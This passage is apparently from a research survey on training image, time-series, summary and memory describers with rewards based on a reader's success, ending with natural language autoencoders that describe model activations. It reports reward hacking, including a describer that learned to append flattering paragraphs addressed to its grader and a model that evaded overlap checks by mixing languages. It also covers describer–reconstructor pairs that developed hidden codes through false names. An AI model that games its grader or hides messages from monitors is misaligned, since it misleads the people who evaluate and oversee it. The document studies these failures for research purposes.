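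ClaimDiff-RL's own reward scores errors individually. The judge lists the differences between the describer's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the picture, since either caption can be wrong. A false claim usually has a weight of 1.6, a missing fact 1.25 and a style error 1.

Suppose the describer correctly calls the café's umbrella blue but omits the nut warning, while the reference includes the warning but calls the umbrella red. The describer's errors weigh 1.25 and the reference's 1.6. The describer scores about 0.55 on ClaimDiff-RL's scale, where 0.5 means the two captions are equally good. If it had mentioned the warning, the only remaining difference would be the colour, and it would score 1.

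Under this reward, any omission counts if the reference contains the fact and the judge notices it's missing, so the remaining gaps are mostly those in the reference. Unlike the reader-accuracy reward, this reward doesn't depend on how often people ask about nuts.

Changing the weights trades one kind of error for the other. *ClaimDiff-RL* measures this on 160 pictures with captions written by people.

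| Weights (style, missing fact, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from equal weights to the default weights removes about two hallucinations for each additional missing fact. A claim counts as a hallucination here only if the picture contradicts it, not if the picture merely fails to support it. A drink invented for an unreadable menu board, for example, would not be counted.

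The same Gemini model wrote the reference captions for training, supplied the reward and judged the results, so a describer could score well partly by learning what Gemini rates highly. Three human experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them. Agreement with GPT-5.2, a model from a different company, was weaker. The two models' rankings of captions had a correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. The correlation for hallucinations was lower on captions written after reinforcement learning (about 0.45) than on those written before (0.65). ClaimDiff-RL attributes this difference to subtler remaining errors. People in Pang and colleagues' experiment similarly found a trained model's errors harder to catch.

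### A quota for hedges

A describer can avoid making a false claim by writing "possibly blue" or "blue or red". ClaimDiff-RL discourages this in two ways. The judge treats a hedge as an error if the picture clearly shows the answer, but accepts it if the picture is ambiguous. A separate program counts phrases such as "perhaps", "might be" and "hard to tell". Each caption can include one hedge per 90 words without penalty, and every further one cuts its reward by about 10%. Five extra hedges cut it by about 40%.

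With the counting program, the describer hedged about half as often without making more claims that the judge counted as false. Hedges fell from 1.75% of the words in its captions to 0.89%. In a 200-word caption, that is a drop from about 3.5 hedges to about 1.8, just within the allowance of two for that length. Hallucinations changed little, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

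The program that penalizes hedges beyond a quota can't distinguish useful doubt from evasion, because it doesn't check the description against the picture. A describer that is 60% sure of an umbrella's colour gets the same penalty for an extra "probably" as one that is certain and hedges anyway. The program even penalizes "approximately", which may be the most accurate word for a number read off a chart. A describer that has used up its quota therefore does better to state its best guess without hedging or say nothing.

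### Picking the right series from a line-up

Multiple-choice questions test only the details that someone thought to ask about. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single task for a describer of time series, such as hourly electricity use. The describer, again Qwen2.5-VL-3B, sees a line chart and writes a caption. A frozen text-only reader, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then receives the caption and four series printed as numbers, and must pick the series the caption describes. The reader tries four times, with the right series in a different position each time, and the describer's reward rises with the share of correct picks.

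The three wrong series are real ones of the same length, chosen to have nearly the same average, spread, minimum and maximum as the right one. On held-out charts, the reader's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 90.4% during training, compared with 25% for guessing.

When Zhang and colleagues drew the wrong series at random instead of using close alternatives, the reader reached about 99% accuracy, but the captions were worse. A predictor that reconstructed the original series from the captions alone made errors 14% larger. Random series usually differ in their general level, so the describer can earn full reward by stating that level and leaving out the finer shape. As the theory predicts, the describer had learned to omit whatever the reader didn't need.

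### Whether a false value gives itself away

Zhang and colleagues argue that the line-up rewards only grounded content, because an invented value that matches a wrong series leads the reader to pick that series. A small example shows how far this argument holds. Suppose four series show the number of customers in a café each hour. At 3 p.m., the right series shows 40 customers and the others show 20, 55 and 70. The caption mentions only the 3 p.m. figure, and the reader picks the series with the closest value.

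- If the describer invents "70", the reader picks the wrong series and the describer earns nothing.
- If it invents "45", the right series is still the closest and the describer earns full reward.
- If it gives the correct figure and adds that rain kept people away, the reward doesn't change, because the numbers neither confirm nor contradict the rain.

A reader may also pick the right series from a caption with eight correct figures and one false one, so the false figure often goes unpenalized. The argument therefore holds for values that fit a wrong series better and matter enough to change the reader's choice. These include many more details than a handful of questions would cover, but not every statement in the caption.

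The main results don't test the argument directly. One score, the share of reference captions whose content the generated caption implies, rose from 0.296 to 0.400 on the BEDTime benchmark, but false additions don't necessarily lower this score. Checking whether the reference supports the generated caption would have been more informative about additions, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that check. They warn that the reward doesn't guarantee that every statement is correct.

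Reconstruction gives some indirect evidence that the figures in the captions are accurate. On electricity demand, the predictor's error fell from 0.435 with the untrained describer's captions to 0.136 with the trained one's, so the figures must carry a lot of information about the series. However, the predictor had learned from the same describer's captions, so it could have learned to correct for any regular exaggeration in the figures.

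### Questions that never ask for a value

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same describer with a CapRL-style reward, and its captions became less useful for identifying a series. On BEDTime, readers not used in training picked the right series 55.0% of the time from the untrained describer's captions, 44.8% after CapRL-style training and 70.9% after line-up training.

The questions explain much of this. The model that wrote them was told not to ask for exact values, because the charts didn't label individual points. Only 27.9% of the 95,329 questions then passed a check against the raw numbers. Of those, 99.4% offered four time intervals as the options, typically asking when a series reached its highest or lowest point.

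The describer learned to provide what these questions asked for, and reader accuracy on held-out questions rose from 28.7% to 61.9%. In one example, its caption mentions 21 points in time and no values, while the line-up describer's caption for the same series gives nine of each. This is some of the clearest evidence for the prediction about omission. It doesn't show that answering questions is a worse reward in general, because a different question set could have asked for approximate values. Even with these questions, the captions improved reconstruction on two of four datasets, including electricity demand.

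Another 21.5% of the questions had a wrong answer marked as correct, and the remaining 50.6% were ambiguous, impossible to answer from the numbers or otherwise faulty. Without this check, the reward would often have favoured captions that repeated the question writer's mistakes.

A third describer was trained with rewards from a model that graded each caption from 1 to 10. Within about 400 training steps, it was getting top marks almost every time. Nearly all its captions (99.9%) ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader, which took up 43.8% of the text on average. One caption included the claim that it "captures every detail of the chart". The line-up describer wrote no such paragraphs, since praising a caption doesn't help anyone pick out a series. The flattering captions also contained real information, and in five of eight forecasting and reconstruction tests they ranked second among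 the four trained models, behind the line-up describer's.

### Video and sound

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends CapRL to video and adds questions about when things happen, such as when a man first opens a door. It also adds a reward for well-formed timestamps, which checks only that each event ends after it starts and that events appear in order. A made-up time can pass this check, so only the questions can reveal it.

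The extension also rewards brevity, to stop describers from padding captions with text that might contain an answer. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens get the full reward, which then shrinks to zero at 3,072 tokens. Adding a short invented sentence to a caption of ordinary length therefore still carries no penalty.

*AudioMap* (2026) gives audio describers a stricter reader, a frozen language model that fills in blanks in a passage about a recording and chooses an answer only if the caption states or clearly implies it. A describer that leaves something out can't benefit from the reader's lucky guesses, so it gains more by guessing itself. The guess about espresso, worth 0.02 when the reader would otherwise pick at random, would be worth 0.045 when the reader would otherwise decline to answer.

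Such a reader may also discourage hedging. The caption "a violin" states the answer, but "probably a violin" may not state it clearly enough to count. If so, the unhedged guess earns more reward than the honest, hedged one, whereas under CapRL's reward both usually earn the same. *AudioMap* limits this problem by asking only about audible, verifiable details and using the recording to determine which facts are valid. In *Closing the Verification Loop*, a text-only model writes the questions from a reference caption, so the answer key is only as reliable as that caption.

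Other groups reward describers for separate claims, much as ClaimDiff-RL does. *VCap* (2026) uses a reference caption to find possible errors and omissions in a description, but counts only those that can be confirmed in the image or video itself. For videos, it also scores a randomly chosen segment, because a judge watching the whole video tends to miss details that matter only briefly. This gives the describer a reason to include such details even though it can't predict which segment the judge will check.

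*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives full credit for claims that match the reference and reduced credit for other claims that the video supports. A describer would therefore earn reduced credit for mentioning a nut warning that appears in the video but not in the reference.

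## Summarizers and memory writers trained on a reader's success

Fabrication is easier to test for in summaries than in descriptions of photographs, because a checker can compare each sentence of a summary with its source document. Researchers also began rewarding summarizers for a reader's success years before they tried it with image describers.

### Blanks, questions and guard rails

Early summarizers of this kind were trained with questions drawn from human summaries. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) describes blanking out one word in each sentence of a human abstract and rewarding the summarizer if another model could fill the blanks using the summary. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) also uses question answering to reward a summarizer. These summarizers were extractive, meaning they assembled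 summaries from pieces of the document. They could omit things or splice pieces together misleadingly, but they had little room to invent content.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, let the summarizer write its own sentences and drew the questions from the article. One of their measures was the probability that a question-answering model gave to the right answer. Human raters scored summaries for readability and relevance, but not for truth. The probability measure correlated more strongly with those scores (0.33 and 0.31) than did ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with a human summary (0.13 and 0.18).

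Averaging that probability also discourages hedging, for the same reason that an unhedged "blue" scored better than "blue, perhaps red" with a reader who sampled its answers.

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) has the reader fill in blanks in the article instead of answering questions. A program blanks out the 15 words most distinctive of the article, and the reader, a small language model, guesses them using the summary. The reader filled 33% of the blanks correctly with no summary, 48% with a ten-word headline, and 73% with a human summary of about 46 words. The score subtracts the reader's accuracy without the summary, much as the formula q × (s − r) subtracts r.

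A summary helps fill in blanks more by containing the right words than by making correct statements. One 24-word summary began "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit". It garbled who cancelled what but scored 0.33, compared with 0.22 for a shorter, clearer one.

As a safeguard, Laban and colleagues had a second model score fluency, because the blanks never covered words like "the" and nothing else rewarded the summarizer for good English. They also froze both scoring models so that neither could adapt to the summarizer in ways that inflated its score. Summaries lost 2 points for repeating a three-word phrase, stopping mid-sentence or relying on a template such as "X talks with Y about the Z". One penalty was enough to cancel the roughly 1.95 points that a summary received for a coverage score of 0.39. Scialom and colleagues instead kept some ordinary training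 on human summaries. None of these safeguards checks a summary's statements against the article.

Jeong and colleagues describe today's usual methods as training a reward model on choices that people or AI systems make between pairs of outputs. Some developers instead use a judge that looks for unsupported text. Rewards based on a reader's success, meanwhile, are used to train models to write memory for another AI system that has to act on it.

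### Reading a paper with a 500-token memory

MaxIM's first task simulates reading with limited memory. The writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a scientific paper in pieces of about 500 tokens, up to 25 of them at test time. After each piece it rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens, and it never sees the earlier pieces again. At the end, a frozen copy of the same base model answers five multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. The writer doesn't see the questions, which require information from several sections of the paper.

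With the task reward alone, the writer gets only one reward, after the last piece. MaxIM adds two scores after every update. The usefulness score estimates how much the summary raises the probability of the right answers, and the grounding score is the forward measure described earlier. Both scores fade to zero partway through training, and the rest of training uses only the task reward.

The table gives results for 338 test papers and for 500 dialogues from the second task, in which the model keeps notes on a user. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final text against the source.

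| Training | Papers: quiz score | Papers: claims supported | Dialogues: claims contradicted | Dialogues: satisfaction compared with no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 31.3% | 98.04% | 11.04% | −0.09 |
| Imitating another model's summaries | 38.8% | 75.01% | 9.00% | −0.04 |
| MemAgent, an earlier method | 52.9% | 98.35% | 9.35% | −0.28 |
| Task reward only | 54.4% | 98.37% | 7.04% | −0.30 |
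| Task reward and usefulness | 51.5% | 98.39% | 6.48% | −0.18 |
| Usefulness and grounding, no task reward | 50.3% | 98.13% | 10.53% | 0.00 |
| All three (MaxIM) | 66.4% | 97.48% | 4.27% | +0.05 |

On papers, the task reward raised the quiz score by 23 points without increasing the share of unsupported claims. The full method scored even higher on the quiz, but its summaries contained more claims, and a slightly smaller share of them was supported than in any other reward-trained version. Combining the averages gives roughly 0.7 unsupported claims per summary for the untrained writer, 0.8 with the task reward alone and 1.4 with the full method. Scores from a second judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, showed the same pattern.

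A gap in the grounding score may contribute to this. The score measures how well the previous summary and the latest piece of the paper support the new summary, so once an invented claim gets into the summary, it can count as part of the source in the next update.

Training by imitation led to about seven unsupported claims per summary, far more than training with any of the rewards. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over 25 updates. The examples may also have taught the model to add details that weren't in its input. The model that wrote them was given the questions and everything up to that point in the paper, while the imitating model gets only its last summary and the current piece.

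Omission remained a much larger problem than invention. The untrained writer's summary included about 50% of the claims in each of the first five pieces, but only 15% in each of the last five, when the summary was already full. The task reward raised the share for the last five to 20%, and the full method raised it to 27%.

The full method's lead on the quiz also depends on when the extra scores fade. Keeping them throughout training gave 57.1%, barely above the task reward alone. Fading them earlier or later than the chosen schedule gave about 61%.

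### What the option to abstain measures

The quiz lets the reader answer "insufficient information". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point and declining earns nothing. When Jeong and colleagues removed the "insufficient information" option, every method scored between 87.7% and 94.0%. Even 100-token summaries from an untrained writer reached 88.3%, because a reader who knows a paper's topic can rule out most wrong options. With the option available, the same writer scored 7.0%.

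This drop occurred because the reader declined 92% of the questions, following a prompt that told it to answer only when the summary held enough evidence. The penalty doesn't explain the drop, since it makes answering worthwhile for any reader more than 25% sure, and a reader who was right 88.3% of the time would have earned about 84% by answering everything. The score therefore measures how much the summary states outright, as a test of memory should, but it depends on the reader following the prompt's instruction.

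It also gives some evidence about false details. The scores and the rates at which the reader declined to answer imply that it was right about 97–99% of the time when it did answer, whether the writer was untrained, trained on the task reward alone or trained with the full method, so invented details that led it to wrong answers must have been rare.

When used as a reward, though, this kind of test increases the gain from an informed guess, as the strict reader for audio describers did. Inventing the espresso on the café's menu board would earn 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.55/3), or about 0.027, even after the penalty for wrong answers, compared with the 0.02 it earns when the reader would otherwise guess at random.

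### Notes on what a user wants

In the dialogue task, the writer keeps notes on things such as a user's goals, expertise, mood and patience, under ten fixed headings and within 1,024 tokens. Another model plays the user and keeps a hidden record of the user's true state. At the end of the conversation, Gemini 3.0 Flash compares the notes with the hidden record and scores them. The reward is this score rather than a reader's accuracy.

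The task reward alone cut the share of contradicted claims from 11.04% to 7.04%, and the full method cut it to 4.27%. But the full method's notes were much longer, so estimating the number of contradicted claims from the averages gives a different result.

| Training | Supported claims | Contradicted claims | Claims neither supported nor contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
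| Task reward only | 23.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All three | 40.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

By this estimate, the full method added many supported claims but removed no more of the contradicted ones. The number of claims that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts, the closest match here to plausible fabrication, rose slightly with each step.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the notes were useful by giving them to a frozen assistant that otherwise saw only the previous exchange and the user's latest message. GPT-4.1 then rated how satisfied the simulated user would be, on a scale from 1 to 10. The assistant averaged 8.58 with no notes, 8.28 with notes from a writer trained on the task reward alone, and 8.63 with the full method's notes. The full method's improvement is within the margin of error. In the 158 longest conversations, where memory should matter most, the full method gained 0.11 points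 over having no notes and the version with no task reward gained 0.18, but these differences are also within the margin of error.

The rater's scores for the final notes barely reflected this. The notes scored 8.79 out of 10 with the task reward alone and 9.00 with the full method. Jeong and colleagues point out that the reward covers only the final notes, while the assistant relies on the notes at every turn, so mistakes in the middle of a conversation can mislead the assistant without lowering the writer's reward.

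That is plausible, but the contradiction rates can't confirm it because they also come from the final notes. The rates also don't track satisfaction. The untrained notes contained more contradictions than the notes produced by training on the task reward, yet they lowered satisfaction by only 0.09. Perhaps the trained notes were more specific, and the assistant acted on them more often.

Comparisons at earlier turns are more informative. After five turns, GPT-4.1 preferred the task-reward notes to the untrained ones 82.1% of the time for usefulness and 70.5% for truthfulness. It preferred the full method's notes to the untrained ones 79.5% of the time for usefulness and 78.6% for truthfulness. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to guesses about the user. Having to fill in a form with ten headings encourages guessing. After a single basic question about spreadsheets, there is little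 to write under "expertise", but "beginner" is a good guess, and the rater will reward it if it matches the hidden record.

### How the lemma fares

According to the lemma in the same paper, a writer rewarded only for making the answers predictable can fill leftover space with plausible inventions. In the results on papers, such inventions did not increase under the task reward. On dialogues, contradictions fell, but claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted rose slightly.

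None of this refutes the lemma, which establishes only that the objective permits invention. The experiments don't test the lemma directly, because no version was trained on the usefulness score alone. The closest version, which combined usefulness with the task reward, had the highest support on papers (98.39%) and fewer contradictions on dialogues than the task reward alone. Jeong and colleagues emphasize that its contradiction rate was higher than the full method's, 6.48% against 4.27%. But its notes were shorter, and by the same kind of estimate as before, they contained about 1.6 contradicted claims, fewer than the full method's 1.9.

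Also, the lemma's spare room might not exist for papers. Five answers need only about 10 bits, but the writer doesn't know which five questions are coming, so it has to compress up to 12,500 tokens into 500 while preparing for any of them. An invented sentence then takes the place of a fact that could have earned reward.

### Other memory writers

Few measurements of fabrication exist for other systems of this kind. Jeong and colleagues ran one of them, MemAgent, as a baseline on their own tasks. It also learns to rewrite a text memory from a reward at the end of a task. On papers, it did about as well as the task reward alone. On dialogues, its notes had more contradictions (9.35%) and lowered satisfaction by almost as much. Jeong and colleagues also mention MemGPT and Mem-α, which manage memory mainly through tool calls, but didn't test them.

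*KuaFu* stores its memory of a user's history as vectors instead of text. The final stage of training froze these vectors and updated only the model that answers from them. This stage produced the large fall in fabrication reported earlier and raised the share of fully correct answers from 56% to 90%. Since the memory didn't change, many of the earlier fabrications must have arisen when the model read it, and checking the memory for false claims wouldn't catch them.

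An agent that condenses its own history for later use is both reporter and reader. If it keeps learning in both roles, it could develop a private code. MaxIM's writer also reads its own earlier summaries, but when it summarizes papers, the final summary has to make sense to a frozen reader.

### Paying for support by the source

A more direct way to prevent fabrication is to reward a summarizer when a judge finds nothing unsupported in its text. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained such a judge on human labels and used it to reward Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They compared this reward with one for good writing and with two ways of combining them. They measured hallucination rates on summaries of 831 documents.

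| Reward | Summaries in which the judge found a hallucination | Creative writing score | Score on hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Support only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Writing counts only if the judge finds no hallucination | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding support alone cut hallucinations by nine-tenths, but the summaries became shorter and the model got worse at other tasks. Rewarding writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate. Giving the writing reward only after a clean verdict kept most of the gain in faithfulness and improved both other scores over the untrained model. That version's training also moved gradually from creative tasks to summaries and question answering. Reversing the order gave a hallucination rate of 9.64%, higher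 than the untrained model's.

The same judge supplied the reward and the final measurements. On summaries with human labels, it detected only 61% of those containing a hallucination. Training could therefore have replaced hallucinations the judge detects with ones it misses, and the true hallucination rate is probably higher than 0.72%. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

Checking whether the source supports a summary doesn't distinguish a good summary from a copy of the source. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* when they used an automatic hallucination detector's score as a model's reward.

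1. The model began copying its source word for word.
2. They penalized overlapping phrases, and it began mixing Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check.
3. They required one language throughout, and it fell into repetitive patterns.
4. They penalized the repetition as well.

The finished model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on the same detector, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. Its average on general benchmarks fell by about half a point. The model also had a lot of other training, including examples of declining to answer when the evidence was missing, so the lower hallucination rate can't be attributed to the reward alone.

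Under a tight length limit, a reader-accuracy reward should discourage copying, because copied sentences usually waste space. News articles are an exception because journalists put the main points first. In Laban and colleagues' measurements, the first 24 words of an article helped the reader fill 54% of the blanks, and a human summary of about that length helped it fill 53%. At 46 words, the human summaries did better than the article's opening, 73% to 65%.

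### Stated facts and inferred states

The gap between MaxIM's two tasks existed before any training. The untrained writer's claims were supported 98% of the time on papers and 84% on dialogues. A paper states its methods and results, so a writer can fill limited space with supported claims. Users rarely state their patience or expertise, so notes on these have to go beyond what the user said, and no reward can supply the missing evidence.

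The reward's coverage also differed. For papers, the questions could concern almost anything, and the summary had room for only a small part of it. For dialogues, the rater looked at every heading but only at the end, so the notes that the assistant used along the way were never scored. Correctness fell slightly in CapRL, where each photograph had a few questions and the captions were long enough to hold many details that no question covered.

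This comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks also differ in format, length and type of reward. A cleaner experiment would keep the same papers and 500-token limit and change only the questions. One group of writers would train on questions about results the papers state, and another on questions about things the papers only imply, such as why the researchers chose one method over another. If the need to infer encourages fabrication, the second group should make more unsupported claims.

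## Describers of a model's internal activations

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. It reflects what the model has read so far and influences what it writes next. An activation contains no words, so people can't read this source directly as they would a paper or a conversation.

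In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for describing activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adapts the autoencoder, a standard design in which one network compresses an input and another rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is a description in English.

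### From numbers to words and back

The system uses three copies of one language model.

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text. A program copies one of its activations, usually from a middle or late layer.
2. The describer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers.
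4. The program measures the squared distance between the two lists. The describer earns more the smaller the distance is, and the reconstructor learns from the same error.

The describer is thus a reporter, and the reconstructor is a reader that learns alongside it. The reader has to recover the whole activation rather than answer a set of questions, but some facts still affect the describer's reward more than others. If a fact barely shifts the activation, the describer loses little reward by omitting it, however much a safety auditor would want to know it, just as the café reporter loses little by omitting the nut warning.

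Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0.

Untrained copies of the target model write nonsense about activations, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer and the reconstructor first learn from these guesses, which brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward doesn't require readable English, and in early runs without a warm start, some describers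 ended up writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

### Right theme, wrong name

The finished descriptions are readable but contain many made-up details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had read. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions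 of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Over training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined, but the descriptions became more informative. In a test, they also helped an AI auditor find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and checking conclusions by other methods.

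### Why a related falsehood can pay

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to find out which ones the reconstructor relied on. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy.

A made-up example shows how a false claim can help. Suppose a passage is about King Sejong of Korea, and its activation is 8 along some direction. The average along that direction is 3 for Korean kings in general, 7 for King Jungjong and −2 for Louis XIV.

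| Description | Reconstructor's guess | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "King Sejong" | 8 | 0 |
| "King Jungjong" | 7 | 1 |
| "A Korean king" | 3 | 25 |
| "Louis XIV" | −2 | 100 |

The description that names the wrong Korean king scores nearly as high as the one that names the right king, and far higher than the true but vague description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) interpret the deletion results this way in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right activation, and that a description can do so while saying something false about the activation. They think true claims help more because they tend to lie closest to the activation. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the results don't show whether claims about the model's own reasoning are true.

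A related system, which Chalnev developed independently of the Anthropic team, gives similar evidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, rather than as evidence that the descriptions are good.

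Even if true claims help more than false ones, training can teach the describer to replace a false name with the correct one, "Sejong", only if the activation reveals which king the passage is about. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with probes, simple decoders fitted to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the gist. Many names may therefore be as blurred to the describer as the café's menu board was to the reporter. In those cases, the describer is still rewarded more for guessing a likely name than for giving none.

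Reconstruction error can, in principle, reward a describer for reporting its uncertainty. Suppose the describer is 60% sure of one king and 40% sure of another, and the activations for the two kings are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the describer names only the likelier king and the reconstructor takes the name literally, the average squared error is 0.80. If the describer gives both names with their odds, the reconstructor can choose a vector of length 1 that points between the two, reducing the error to 0.56.

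A reconstructor trained alongside the describer can learn to correct for overconfidence. When a description names only one of several possible kings, the reconstructor may still output a vector between the ones for each king. Hedging then doesn't improve the describer's score, though a person reading the same description may simply believe the name.

### Where the inventions come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think reinforcement learning is unlikely to encourage invention directly, because the rate of false claims stayed flat. Their method leaves room for invention in other ways. The describer is a complete language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. The warm-start instructions also ask Claude to imagine another model's processing, which the researchers say "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

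The researchers also checked whether the describer and the reconstructor had developed a private code. If the wording or order of a description carries a hidden message, rewriting the description should destroy it. They shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. The reduction didn't grow over training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to a few sentences reduced quality much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden code, though they expect that enough training would eventually produce one.

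These tests would miss a code that uses false names. If "market" came to mean "forest", a faithful French translation would still contain the French word for market. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on both.

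All five ordinary training runs produced such codes. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the describer's output, the share of coded words that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their effect. The stories had fixed templates and small vocabularies, which probably made codes easy to learn. The same swap would be a useful test for describers of larger models.

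### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers tested the warm start's influence in another 2026 study. They used Anthropic's code to train two describers for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start. For one describer, they told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in both describers' output, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text and giving partial credit.

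| Claude's guesses | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second describer reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the second describer very slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful.

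A few true details may account for most of the reconstructor's accuracy. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. A describer trained on only the last paragraph of each guess, which concerns the end of the text, reached 0.67. The false claims may also carry information. If Claude invents different things for different kinds of text, the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which kinds.

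Training did remove falsehoods that carried no information. The researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The describer learned to copy it, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning it had disappeared from every description. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave no information about any particular activation, and it used up part of each description's 150-token limit.

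In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. References to Carthage remained in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. So a tight length limit seems to remove filler, but it gives the describer no reason to remove an invention that helps the reconstructor.

### False names that carry information

A 2026 forum post reported an experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, a larger open model, that tested which parts of a description the reconstructor uses. Reinforcement learning had raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.185 to 0.413, but a language model judge found no support in the text for about 90% of the descriptions' specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations.

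The experimenter then rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. Swapping the specifics for others of the same kind, such as one company for another, lowered the fraction by an average of 0.219, or about half. Changing the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. In one description, replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" with "Austin" lowered the fraction by 0.89, while rewriting the themes lowered it by 0.003. The gap was larger for Anthropic's public describers, where swapping specifics lowered the fraction by 0.394 and changing topics and styles lowered it by 0.103.

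Most of the specifics were unsupported, so false ones probably carried some of this information. The averages can't show how much, because the swaps also changed the roughly 10% of specifics that the text supported, and those may matter more than the rest.

Dingeto's audit of the public describer for Qwen2.5-7B seems to contradict this result. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of them had a clear effect on reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing whole descriptions lowered the reconstruction score from 0.84 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Dingeto concluded that the score depends on a description's gist.

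The two results may be compatible, because names can convey the gist. "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" suggest Microsoft and maps. If only one name is changed, the other remains as a clue, but changing both makes the description suggest payments in Texas instead. The size of the edits also matters, since Dingeto found that reconstruction seemed about seven times as dependent on specifics when edits altered more than the intended claim.

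### Paying for names that appear in the text

In the same forum post, the experimenter tried to make the specifics true by adding a second reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar items in the description that also appear in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but the text contains only Jake, this reward is 0.5.

| Further training steps | Fact-checking score | Variance explained |
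|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.4126 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.4172 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.4194 |

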